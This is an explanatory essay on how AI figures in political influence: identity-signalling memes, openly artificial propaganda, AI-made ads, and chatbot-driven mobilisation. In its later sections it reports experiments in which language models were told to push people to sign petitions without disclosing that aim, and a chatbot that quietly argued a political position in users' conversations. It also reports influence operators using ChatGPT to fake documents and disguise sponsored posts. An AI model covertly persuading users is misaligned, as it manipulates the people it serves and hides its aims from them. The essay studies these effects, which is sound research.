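People who run influence campaigns already use AI, though two recent cases look more like old-fashioned deception than like swarms. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with traditional tactics, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

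The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media. Of the tactics OpenAI described, this was the closest to synthetic consensus, but the comments appeared to attract little attention. Some of the Russian claims spread further, perhaps because a research centre gave them credibility that new accounts lack.

An official denial proves that a claim has spread, but not that anyone believed it. Even if nobody did, the denial may have changed what people expected of each other. By Chwe's reasoning, viewers who saw a denial on national television would learn that everyone else had heard the accusation too, which they could not learn just from a document passed around online.

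OpenAI can report only the operations it notices on its own services. It wouldn't see a swarm running on a downloaded model, and the most convincing accounts are the least likely to attract an investigation. The published evidence is mostly articles, posts and reactions to them, which can't show whether readers came to think that their neighbours believed a claim. The campaigns' effect on expectations therefore remains unknown.

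## Showing loyalty to a group

People often post political claims that they have not checked and may not believe. Someone may have deceived them, but they may also be engaging in identity expression, which means saying or sharing something to show which group they belong to, whether or not they believe it. In the decision rule from the first section, identity expression affects s, the social reward for taking part. To use it, a propagandist needs material that supporters will enjoy repeating in front of each other, whether or not it convinces anyone.

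### Rumours before a riot

Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020) argue in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* that false stories about an enemy can help a group act together. They draw on the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who reviewed studies of ethnic riots around the world and concluded that rumours play a key part in the build-up to massacres. In a typical rumour, the other group is powerful, has poisoned wells or killed children, and is about to attack.

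Petersen and colleagues think such rumours focus everyone's attention on the same enemy at the same moment, rather than making people run away, as one might expect. Someone who passes a rumour on is telling the others "I am ready", and those who hear it are working out how many are ready. Horowitz observed that more gruesome rumours were followed by worse violence. Petersen and colleagues take this to mean that a rumour also suggests how much force the group should use.

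Whether a story is true matters little for showing loyalty to a group, but false stories have some advantages. Real events are rarely horrifying enough to hold everyone's attention. People also lose reputation when they are caught spreading falsehoods, so it helps that a story about something that happened in secret is hard to disprove, and that the person sharing it can add that it might not be true.

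Horowitz's pattern has other possible explanations. People who already want extreme violence may tell the worst stories to justify it, and some listeners may simply believe the stories and be terrified. Petersen and colleagues say they are offering hypotheses rather than firm evidence, including when they claim that natural selection shaped this behaviour. The argument about coordination could be right even if the evolutionary one is wrong.

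### Absurd claims as proof of commitment

A group in a conflict also needs to know which members will stay when staying becomes hard. Agreeing with an obvious truth reveals nothing about this, because anyone can do it. Repeating something outsiders find absurd or disgusting reveals more, because it makes the speaker less welcome elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier compares this to burning bridges. One of Petersen and colleagues' examples is the old antisemitic lie that Jews murder babies and bake with their blood. Hardly anyone would come up with this alone, so a person who repeats it has probably spent time among antisemites and given up on being respectable to anyone else.

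Dan Williams develops the same idea in *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*. The behavior resembles what Wedeen saw in Syria, where the state punished people for staying silent, but here people speak voluntarily and outsiders punish them for it.

A rumour meant to win over undecided people should be hard to disprove, but a claim that a group's existing members use to prove their loyalty may work better if it is plainly false. Petersen and colleagues suggest that this is why established groups can drift towards stranger and stranger beliefs.

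They also think that blatant falsehoods can make a leader look dominant. A politician who denies what everyone can see shows contempt for the people who will object. They cite research in which Americans who opposed the political establishment found an obvious liar appealing because the lies showed disrespect for the establishment's rules. Lying this way helps only people who already have some power, since people don't rally around a liar who has none.

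People can be sincere when they show loyalty in these ways. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams discusses a poll that asked Democrats whether they would prefer Donald Trump's re-election or a meteor that wiped out humanity. The meteor was the choice of 62 per cent, and Williams thinks almost none of them meant it. But he expects many people to end up believing the claims that their group rewards. Keeping up a lie takes effort and feels uncomfortable, while a false belief about something like climate change does the person who holds it almost no harm, because one person's opinion rarely changes policy.

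### Who shares false news

In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested several motives for sharing fake news against what people posted. They surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018–19 and collected 2.7 million of their tweets with permission. About 85,000 tweets linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of these, just under 4 per cent, linked to sites with a history of publishing fake news. Some of the researchers give these figures in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*.

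People who reported more hostility to the other party shared more links to these sites, and the relationship was strongest among Republicans who disliked Democrats. Political knowledge and the tendency to think analytically made little difference. There was also some evidence that people shared the links because they wanted to disrupt society.

Hostility also predicted sharing stories from mainstream outlets, so the researchers see fake news as one more source of material for attacking opponents. To explain why Republicans shared more fake news, they compared over 500,000 headlines from different kinds of outlet. Only the pro-Republican fake news sites consistently described Democrats more negatively than Republicans. Republicans who wanted to attack Democrats may therefore have had to look further from the mainstream, while Democrats could find negative stories about Republicans in ordinary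 newspapers.

These results fit the idea that people share fake news to express their identity, but they also fit sincere belief, because someone who hates a party may readily believe the worst about it. The researchers told PsyPost, in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims from correlations. The results also can't rule out carelessness. The Brookings article acknowledges that teaching people to spot fabricated stories, and reminding them to use credible sources, seems to make them less inclined to share falsehoods, which suggests that at least some people who share them care about the truth.

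*Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the audience matters. It combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two experiments on more than 3,300 people, and found that a key driver of partisan sharing was people's belief that their audience shared their politics. This supports a social motive but fits poorly with the idea of burning bridges. Someone who shares a claim only among friends risks little contempt from outsiders and may just want to be liked.

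### Plainly wrong answers

The clearest evidence that some people say things they do not believe comes from a survey about two photographs. After Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever, although pictures showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, surveyed 1,388 American adults about photographs of the two crowds. They asked half the respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half which photograph had more people.

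| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41 per cent | 8 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |

People who had never seen the photographs could have got the first question wrong by guessing in their own side's favour. That can't explain wrong answers to the second question, because people could see the answer. Most Trump voters, 85 per cent, got it right. Allowing for the 2 or 3 per cent who will misread any question, about one Trump voter in eight seems to have given a false answer to support him. Ross and Levy later repeated the study in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* and found the same effect, but smaller.

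Research on a more consequential claim, that fraud decided the 2020 election, produced a very different result. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) studied whether people who made this claim meant it. They ran four online surveys, with almost 14,000 responses in total, and tried several ways to find out what people really believed.

They asked some respondents to put their feelings aside and answer honestly. They gave others a chance to express related sentiments, in case people were using the fraud question to voice general support for Trump. They also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and only some of the lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count were 2.0 without that statement and 2.4 with it, about 40 per cent of people would agree with it, without anyone having to say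 so individually. None of these methods produced a statistically significant change, and no estimated change among Republicans was larger than two percentage points.

Graham and Yair then offered bets on future events. Paying people for correct answers can fail when they distrust the researchers, because they may give the answer they think the researchers believe. These bets avoid that problem because everyone can see who won. In November 2020, about 80 per cent of Republicans who predicted that Trump would overturn the election result appeared sincere. In July 2021, when some of his allies said he would soon return to office, more than 90 per cent of Republicans who predicted this appeared sincere.

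The respondents were not a representative sample, and the bets concerned predictions that followed from the fraud claim, not the claim itself. But the different methods gave similar results, so belief in the stolen election is hard to dismiss as insincere. About half of those who endorsed the claim were confident it was true, and the rest thought it was probably true. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports a newer study in which partisan disagreements about the economy also seemed sincere.

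The two results may differ because people could directly check only one of the claims. A respondent looking at two photographs can hardly be sincerely mistaken about which crowd is larger. Nobody can see a whole election, so a false claim about an election is much easier to believe.

### Telling the motives apart

People may share a false claim out of loyalty, but also because they believe it, are not paying attention, or find it funny. These explanations lead to different predictions, at least when the motives are not mixed.

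| Motive | If people stand to lose money by being wrong | If their own side is watching | Outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty without belief | They drop the claim | They share it more | They do not act on it |
| Sincere belief | They stand by it | Little change | They act on it when they can |
| Inattention | They check it and often drop it | Little change | They correct themselves once they notice |
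| Entertainment | They say it was only a joke | They share whatever the audience finds funny | They forget it |

Williams adds some signs that a belief serves to signal loyalty. Outsiders have almost no reason to hold it, believers advertise it widely, and it is most common among those who most need the group's approval. It also has little effect on how believers otherwise behave. His example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory from the 2016 American election about a child-trafficking ring in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. If its tens of thousands of supporters believed it, we would expect many of them to have called the police or gone to help. Only one appears to have done anything like this, and most of the others who acted left the restaurant one-star reviews.

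That is suggestive, but people often don't act on what they sincerely believe, especially when acting is dangerous. Someone who thought senior politicians ran the ring might also see little point in calling the police. The stolen-election claim doesn't fit Williams's last mark well, because some people who repeated it later stormed the Capitol.

A harder problem is that people can be both loyal and sincere. If they come to believe what their group rewards, they will bet and act on it, and the tests in the table will classify them as ordinary believers. Graham and Yair can show that people meant what they said, but not why they came to believe it. Levy (2024) discusses the possibility that some people mistake another attitude for a belief and report it as one. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that we use two concepts of belief in everyday life, one to predict what people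 will do and the other to signal social identity. So for some political claims, the question of whether people really believe them may not have a single answer.

### When making an image is free but sharing it is not

Absurd political images can still signal loyalty even though AI makes them much easier to produce, because much of the sacrifice comes from sharing them under one's own name, and AI does not reduce that. In the model of hard propaganda, by contrast, easier production threatens the signal.

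Suppose that posting an offensive meme earns a member the group's trust, and that this trust is worth 6 (the numbers here are invented). A committed member has few friends outside the group, so he loses only 2 in reputation by posting it. A half-hearted member wants to stay on good terms with colleagues and relatives, so he loses 8.

| | Effort of making the meme | Committed member's net gain | Half-hearted member's net gain |
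|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| AI removes the effort | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Outsiders also become half as shocked | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In the first two cases, only the committed member posts the meme, so posting it still shows commitment after AI has removed the effort. It may even become a better signal. Before AI, a committed member who was bad at drawing, and for whom the effort was 5, would have lost 1 by posting, so she stayed silent and looked half-hearted. With AI, she can post and show her commitment.

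In the third and more worrying case, easily made images become so common that outsiders stop being shocked, so half-hearted members post them too. Members who want to prove their commitment will then need something more offensive. By this reasoning, AI could push groups towards extremes without persuading anyone.

Anonymous accounts have no reputation to lose. An operator could use thousands of them to post the most offensive memes, and real members who mistook them for people would think the group was more committed than it is. A group that suspected this might respond by trusting only members it knew, which would restore the value of posting under one's own name. These predictions follow from the signalling argument, but nobody has yet measured whether AI memes work as proof of loyalty.

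### AI memes in the 2024 American election

There is better evidence about what people make with AI and which images attract attention. For *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues collected 239,526 Instagram images about the presidential election, posted between April and August 2024. They used a language model to identify memes and an OpenAI detection tool to identify AI-generated images. Many of the images could not have deceived anyone. One showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg to mock his debate preparation, and another showed Kamala Harris dressed as Captain America, with an arm growing out of a soldier's head behind her.

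Memes made up about 10 per cent of posts, and 85 per cent of the memes did not use AI. After adjusting for follower count, the meme format was associated with 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more likes and comments. AI images that were not memes received less engagement than other posts, but AI memes received more than the separate effects of AI and the meme format would predict. Chang and colleagues conclude that people still have to choose an image and fit it to a joke that their audience will recognise. Getting the joke right requires knowing the group, even when AI makes the image.

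The parties also used AI differently.

| Type of post | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | 16 per cent |
| Attacking Republicans | 14 per cent |
| Supporting Republicans | 11 per cent |
| Attacking Democrats | 15.5 per cent |

Democratic-leaning accounts used AI slightly more to praise their own side, and Republican-leaning accounts used it more to attack the other side. The two-point gap on the Democratic side is small enough that labelling errors might explain it. Two assistants checked 500 images by hand and found that the automatic labels were right about 85 to 92 per cent of the time. That error rate is high given that the tool classed only about 5 per cent of all the images as AI-generated.

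The data also stop in early August, less than three weeks after Harris replaced Biden as the likely candidate, and cover only one platform. The study does not show that turning a picture into a meme causes more engagement, because accounts that attract more likes may differ in other ways from those that don't. It is also impossible to tell from a like whether somebody wanted to show loyalty or was just amused.

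### Openly artificial propaganda in India and Taiwan

Researchers can learn about motives by asking the people who make the material. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who track online manipulation. In India they also spoke to people who produce political content, including influencers, consultants and advertisers.

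Many people who track manipulation had expected a flood of deepfakes. They saw some, but most of the AI content took other forms. Daepp and colleagues sort portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering.

| | Obviously artificial | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the politician | A cloned voice of the candidate singing | The candidate's own speech, dubbed into other languages with permission |
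| Attacks the politician | A filter that turns the user's face into an angry candidate | A speech altered to add controversial statements |

Deception was not the main reason for using AI in either place. The Indian creators mostly used it to show a politician in a certain light, and they often made its use obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made one picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. He said people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real.

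Creators with a public name also had a lot to lose by deceiving people. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said he would stop getting work if the industry caught him doing something shady. Another creator began adding visible watermarks after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal. The risk of being exposed as a liar differs from the risk of outsiders' contempt, which makes a loyalty signal credible. A known person can risk that contempt without being exposed as a liar by posting an offensive image that is obviously artificial.

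Anonymous troll groups face much weaker restraints, because they can delete old posts or change their names. In India, operators used ChatGPT to vary the wording of paid posts so that a campaign would not look sponsored. This deceives people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are, even if every post is accurate. Creators who agreed to an interview may be more scrupulous than those who refused, or may have wanted to look that way. The interviews are good evidence that openly artificial propaganda is common and deliberate, but we can't tell from them how much deception went unreported.

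### Cartoons from governments

Governments now publish this kind of material too. In October 2025, during the "No Kings" protests against him, President Trump posted an AI video in which he wore a crown and flew a fighter jet that dumped brown sludge on protesters. In 2026, the White House and the Iranian side both used openly artificial videos as propaganda about the war with Iran. Such videos can be useful even if nobody mistakes them for real footage, but people disagree about what they are useful for.

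The videos may rally supporters. A supporter who reposts the sludge video knows that many acquaintances will find it disgusting, so reposting it shows commitment. The Turkish experiments found that government videos can increase supporters' sense of belonging, although those videos were solemn and patriotic.

The videos may also be a way of capturing attention, which would work about as well whether viewers are delighted or appalled. Opponents who repost a video in outrage help spread it, and journalists who discuss it have less time for other topics. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described a similar tactic to Daepp and colleagues as a "denial of service", the term for an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic.

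A video in which a president humiliates his critics might also be meant to intimidate them, and Petersen and colleagues' argument about dominance suggests how this could work. But anyone can make such a video, so it proves little about what the government can do. In a war, for example, a cartoon of enemy ships on fire is much weaker evidence of a government's strength than actually setting one on fire. Attempts to intimidate can also backfire, as when Trump's shows of force in 2020 made his opponents more willing to protest.

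Persuading foreigners is another reason for Iran to make such videos. Viewers abroad who distrust Iranian state television may still share a joke about a president they dislike. AI helps by letting a small team work in languages its members do not speak well, as Indian consultants told Daepp and colleagues. A video that Americans share to mock their own government may do more for Iran than one that only Iranians see.

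All four readings predict that successful videos will spread widely, so view counts cannot show which is right. Knowing who shares the videos would help more. If the purpose is to rally supporters, they should share the videos approvingly and then become more active. If it is to intimidate opponents, they should become more cautious. If it is to capture attention, coverage of other subjects should fall, and if it is to persuade people abroad, attitudes there should change. One video could do several of these things at once, and its makers may not have chosen between them.

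### Slopaganda and changes in belief

Some philosophers think accounts like these underestimate how much AI content changes people's minds. In *Slopaganda* (2025), Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard combine "propaganda" with "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output, to describe AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They think a picture can still be harmful when it is obviously fake.

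Exaggerated political images may also change what people believe. Someone who sees Biden depicted as a cyborg can know that he isn't one and still become more inclined to think of him as decrepit. Chang and colleagues note that audiences sometimes take such images literally, and the Indian creators expected their cartoons to influence how people saw a candidate. Loyalty can also turn into belief, if Williams is right that people tend to believe what their group rewards.

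The disagreement is partly about which belief is at stake, because a picture can change what people think of the person in it even if they don't believe the event it shows. To find out how often this happens, researchers could randomly assign some people to see openly artificial images of a politician, then measure opinions of that politician weeks later. They could also measure people's willingness to share the images, their trust in others who shared them, and their expectations about the group. If opinions changed and the social measures did not, that would favour the slopaganda account, while the opposite result would favour identity expression.

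### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 American midterm elections, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies that the 2024 figure was about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind about 90 per cent of the advertisements.

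Most of that money went on showing the advertisements to people, since AI had already made them cheap to produce. The signalling argument applies less to a paid advertisement, because no friend has risked their reputation by sharing it. The spending shows that campaigns expect the advertisements to be useful, but not whether or how they worked.

The advertisements also varied too much to share one purpose. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, 2026) described uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose its use.

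### Labels and fact-checks where nobody is deceived

A label can help viewers who might mistake the Texas monologue for a real speech, but it adds nothing to an obvious cartoon. Some of the Indian creators labelled their own work, which protected them from legal trouble and, in Shrivastav's view, did not weaken the message. Requiring labels on all AI content would treat the monologue and the cartoon alike, although only the monologue depends on viewers not knowing how it was made.

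Fact-checks face a similar difficulty because, as the Brookings article points out, they are designed for people who want to share true information and need help recognising it. Someone who posts a false story to hurt the other party may not care about the correction, or may switch to a true story that also hurts that party. If the signalling argument is right, a correction could even make the claim more attractive, because condemnation from journalists helps make repeating it a proof of loyalty. That prediction still needs a direct test.

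Corrections are still worthwhile when people are sincere but unsure. About half of those who endorsed the stolen-election claim thought it was only probably true, and evidence might change some of their minds. Corrections may also discourage people who fear looking foolish in front of a mixed audience from repeating false claims, though probably not those writing only for their own side.

When an account posts an image to show loyalty, information about the account may be more useful than information about the image. Daepp and colleagues note that social media platforms give users few signs of an account's past misconduct, and that operators can easily rename an account or delete its old posts. A visible history of name changes and rule violations would make it harder for operators to pass off disposable accounts as committed members, but it would not stop a real supporter from posting a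 cartoon that everyone knows is fake.

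## Moving people who already agree to act

Someone who shares a party's cartoons may still never vote, give money or attend a meeting. Mobilisation means getting people who already support a cause to act. In the decision rule, it lowers the effort of acting, c, or raises the social reward, s, and leaves the value a person places on the cause, g, more or less unchanged.

### Real petitions and real money

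The main evidence that AI can do this comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. They randomly assigned each participant a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition, the welfare of pigs or the voting system. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it, then chatted by text with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the model to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth of the participants were in a control group, which instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

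Everyone then rated the petition and the organisation again and had the chance to sign. To sign, they had to go to a separate web page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. They also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. Participants could raise further money by clicking a button up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, though this result depended on a single petition about child poverty. At the end, participants could switch the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the persuasive AI group was 11.3 percentage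 points more likely not to switch.

The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. On average, the strategies raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points and made people 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 |
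| Planning | Settle when, where and how the person would act | +21.2 |
| Escalating commitment | Move from shared values to small promises to a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Regret | Have the person imagine how doing nothing would feel | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
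| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence for the cause | +16.2 |

The new strategies explain only part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7. Both experiments used the prompt that supplied facts about the issue, and its effect rose too, from about 12 points to 16. The second experiment used newer models and some different petitions, either of which could account for this second increase.

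### Do attitudes and actions move together?

Facts about the issue made AI so persuasive in the experiments described in the first section. Here, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but came last for getting people to sign. In the first experiment, the prompt that told the model to give facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points.

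Hackenburg and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies of the second experiment, it was 0.18.

These figures are too imprecise to support that conclusion on their own. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and for 0.18 across eight strategies it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Both ranges include a moderate link between attitudes and actions. The strategies' effects on attitudes ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 standard deviations, but their effects on signing varied much less, which left little variation in behaviour for attitudes to predict.

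The correlations also compare conditions rather than individual people, so they don't show whether the participants who became keener on a petition were the ones who signed it. But the experiments do show that researchers who choose the prompt that changes attitudes most may choose one of the least effective for getting people to act.

Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition at the start, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A check suggested that the smaller attitude change among supporters was not simply due to a lack of room to move up the scale. The pattern is unsurprising given the decision rule, because an opponent who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still has no reason to sign, whereas someone at 6 may only need to be asked. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating, but it fits campaigners'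 long-held belief that persuading people is different from getting them to act.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also found that an AI's effects on beliefs and on actions can differ. They tested about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, and compared a conversation with an AI to a set of one-sided information cards, which is a tougher comparison than a chat about recycling. On public policy, the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference in donations. On investments, it changed beliefs and how people staked their bonus, but not whether they asked to see an adviser. On health supplements, it changed some beliefs but neither of the actions. So even within one experiment, an effect on one action doesn't reliably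 predict an effect on another.

All these actions were easy and safe. Signing took a minute, carried no punishment and was one click away, at a moment when the researchers were already paying people for their attention. Helping people plan when and where to act could therefore make little difference. It might matter more for an action that is days away and requires travel.

### What gets people to vote

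Voting is such an act, and political scientists have studied how to encourage it for decades. They usually check official records of who voted instead of asking people, which is an advantage over most AI research. Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed 240 American experiments and separated high-profile elections (the November elections in even years, when Americans elect the House of Representatives) from all others.

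A conversation with a canvasser raised turnout by about 3.1 percentage points in high-profile elections and 4.6 points in other elections. But canvassers reach only 25 to 30 per cent of the people they try to visit, volunteer callers 10 to 12 per cent, and professional call centres about 6 per cent. The table combines the effects of conversations with these contact rates, using 30 per cent for canvassing and 10 per cent for volunteer calls. The figures for mail and texts already count everyone on the list.

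| Method | Extra votes per 1,000 people targeted, high-profile elections | Extra votes per 1,000, other elections |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 9 | 14 |
| Volunteer calls | 2 | 4 |
| Paid calls | Under 1 | 1 |
| Texts from a stranger | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary mail | 3 | 5 |
| Mail that applies social pressure | 14 | 25 |

Mail that applies social pressure, for instance by pointing out that voting records are public, raises turnout about five times as much as ordinary mail. It increases the social penalty for staying at home, which is a change in s, and doesn't need to improve anyone's opinion of a candidate.

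The best recent evidence is on text messages. In the 2018 midterms, researchers working with the voting organisation Vote.org randomly assigned about 7.1 million people to receive texts or not. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Messages that only urged people to vote early changed when people voted but not how many did. The messages that raised turnout mentioned election day and the social side of voting.

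AI's 19.7-point effect on petition signing can't be compared directly with the 3-point effect of canvassing, because hardly anyone signs a given petition unprompted, while many of the people a canvasser meets were going to vote anyway. American results also may not hold elsewhere. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016) pooled the European experiments and estimated an effect of 0.8 points per person reached, with a range that includes zero, compared with 2.5 in the United States. In one British experiment, people whom a party had leafleted and tried to canvass were 3.7 points less likely to vote. None of these studies includes a comparable test of an AI that talks to voters at length. The petition experiments show that such conversations can lead people to act, but not how many votes they would produce.

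### Campaigns that text voters with AI

American campaigns have started using such systems anyway. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a virtual assistant built by the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026), a reply rate of about 0.9 per cent. Taylor won easily, but the result can't show whether the assistant helped, because nobody had set aside a comparable group of voters who received no texts.

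Other companies report similar figures. One of Vector Political's partners said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. He also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. The two rates may differ because the same people received several texts, or because many replies were too short to count as conversations. Subtext, which sells a similar service, advertises a campaign in which nearly 71,000 texts brought a 2 per cent response and 115 donations. Some of those donors might have given without the chatbot.

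In most of these campaigns, a person writes the first message and the AI takes over when somebody answers. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. But Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that campaigns had ruined texting through overuse, and that AI was better used to find new ways of reaching people than to rescue one they already hated.

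Controlled studies of AI and turnout are few and have mostly tested neutral information. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the November 2024 ballot measures. It helped them understand the measures but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted. Another AI voter guide, tested on 2,474 people in California and Texas, did increase their stated intention to vote, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. However, raising intentions is easier than raising turnout, and neither tool was designed to turn out one side's voters. A randomised trial during Brazil's October 2026 elections used AI conversations on WhatsApp. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes the trial's aim as reducing conspiracy beliefs and building trust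 in elections, so it will not settle the question of turnout.

### Why reach matters more than skill

A short calculation shows what the reply rates mean. The number of extra actions a campaign gets is

N × r × e

where N is the number of people it contacts, r is the share who have a conversation, and e is the effect of each conversation. Suppose that the Wisconsin campaign had been collecting signatures for a petition. Suppose too that each of the 10,000 people who replied had a full conversation, and that it affected them as much as it affected the paid British participants. Both assumptions are generous, since some replies will have been insults or requests to stop.

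| Scenario | Conversations | Effect of each (points) | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI strategy | 10,000 | 19.7 | 1,970 |
| Best AI strategy | 10,000 | 23.7 | 2,370 |
| Everyone who replies signs, and none would have otherwise | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average strategy, but 5 per cent reply | 55,000 | 19.7 | About 10,800 |

Switching to the best strategy gains 400 signatures. Even a perfect persuader, which is impossible, would collect fewer than an average one with a 5 per cent reply rate. Tappin (2025) argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as the average one.

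The text message inviting people to the conversations may produce more votes than the conversations themselves. If each conversation raised turnout by 3.1 percentage points, as a canvasser's visit does in a high-profile election, 10,000 conversations would produce about 310 votes. A plain text message from a stranger raises turnout by about 0.22 points in the same kind of election, or about 2,400 votes among 1.1 million recipients. The Wisconsin message mentioned that the election was on Tuesday, so it also served as a reminder. But it went to undecided voters, and a campaign gains nothing by turning out people who then vote for the other side.

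The people who reply to a campaign's cold texts may differ from the participants in the experiments. If they are mostly enthusiasts, many will already have decided to act, and the AI can add little. If they are sympathetic but passive, the effect could be larger than 19.7 points. Either way, about 99 per cent of the people who receive the texts will not reply.

### When the audience is already there

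A company that runs a popular assistant has no such problem, because its users open the app every day. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot quietly argued for or against a basic income, might suggest that this matters little, since the chatbot brought up the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Users seldom bring up politics themselves either. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and users asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01 per cent.

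But those limits apply to slipping an argument into a conversation about something else. The company can put a reminder to vote on the home screen without waiting for a relevant conversation, and many users would regard it as a service. Velez and colleagues estimate that, without their changes to the daily digest and home page, the chatbot's message would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many users.

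Timing would help as well. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the effect on attitudes was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall effect. Users were not randomly assigned to that group, so this is only weak evidence that timing matters. Still, a company that wanted votes could send its reminders on election day.

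An assistant can also find someone's polling station, explain a form or draft a letter to a legislator, which lowers c for people who were willing to act but busy.

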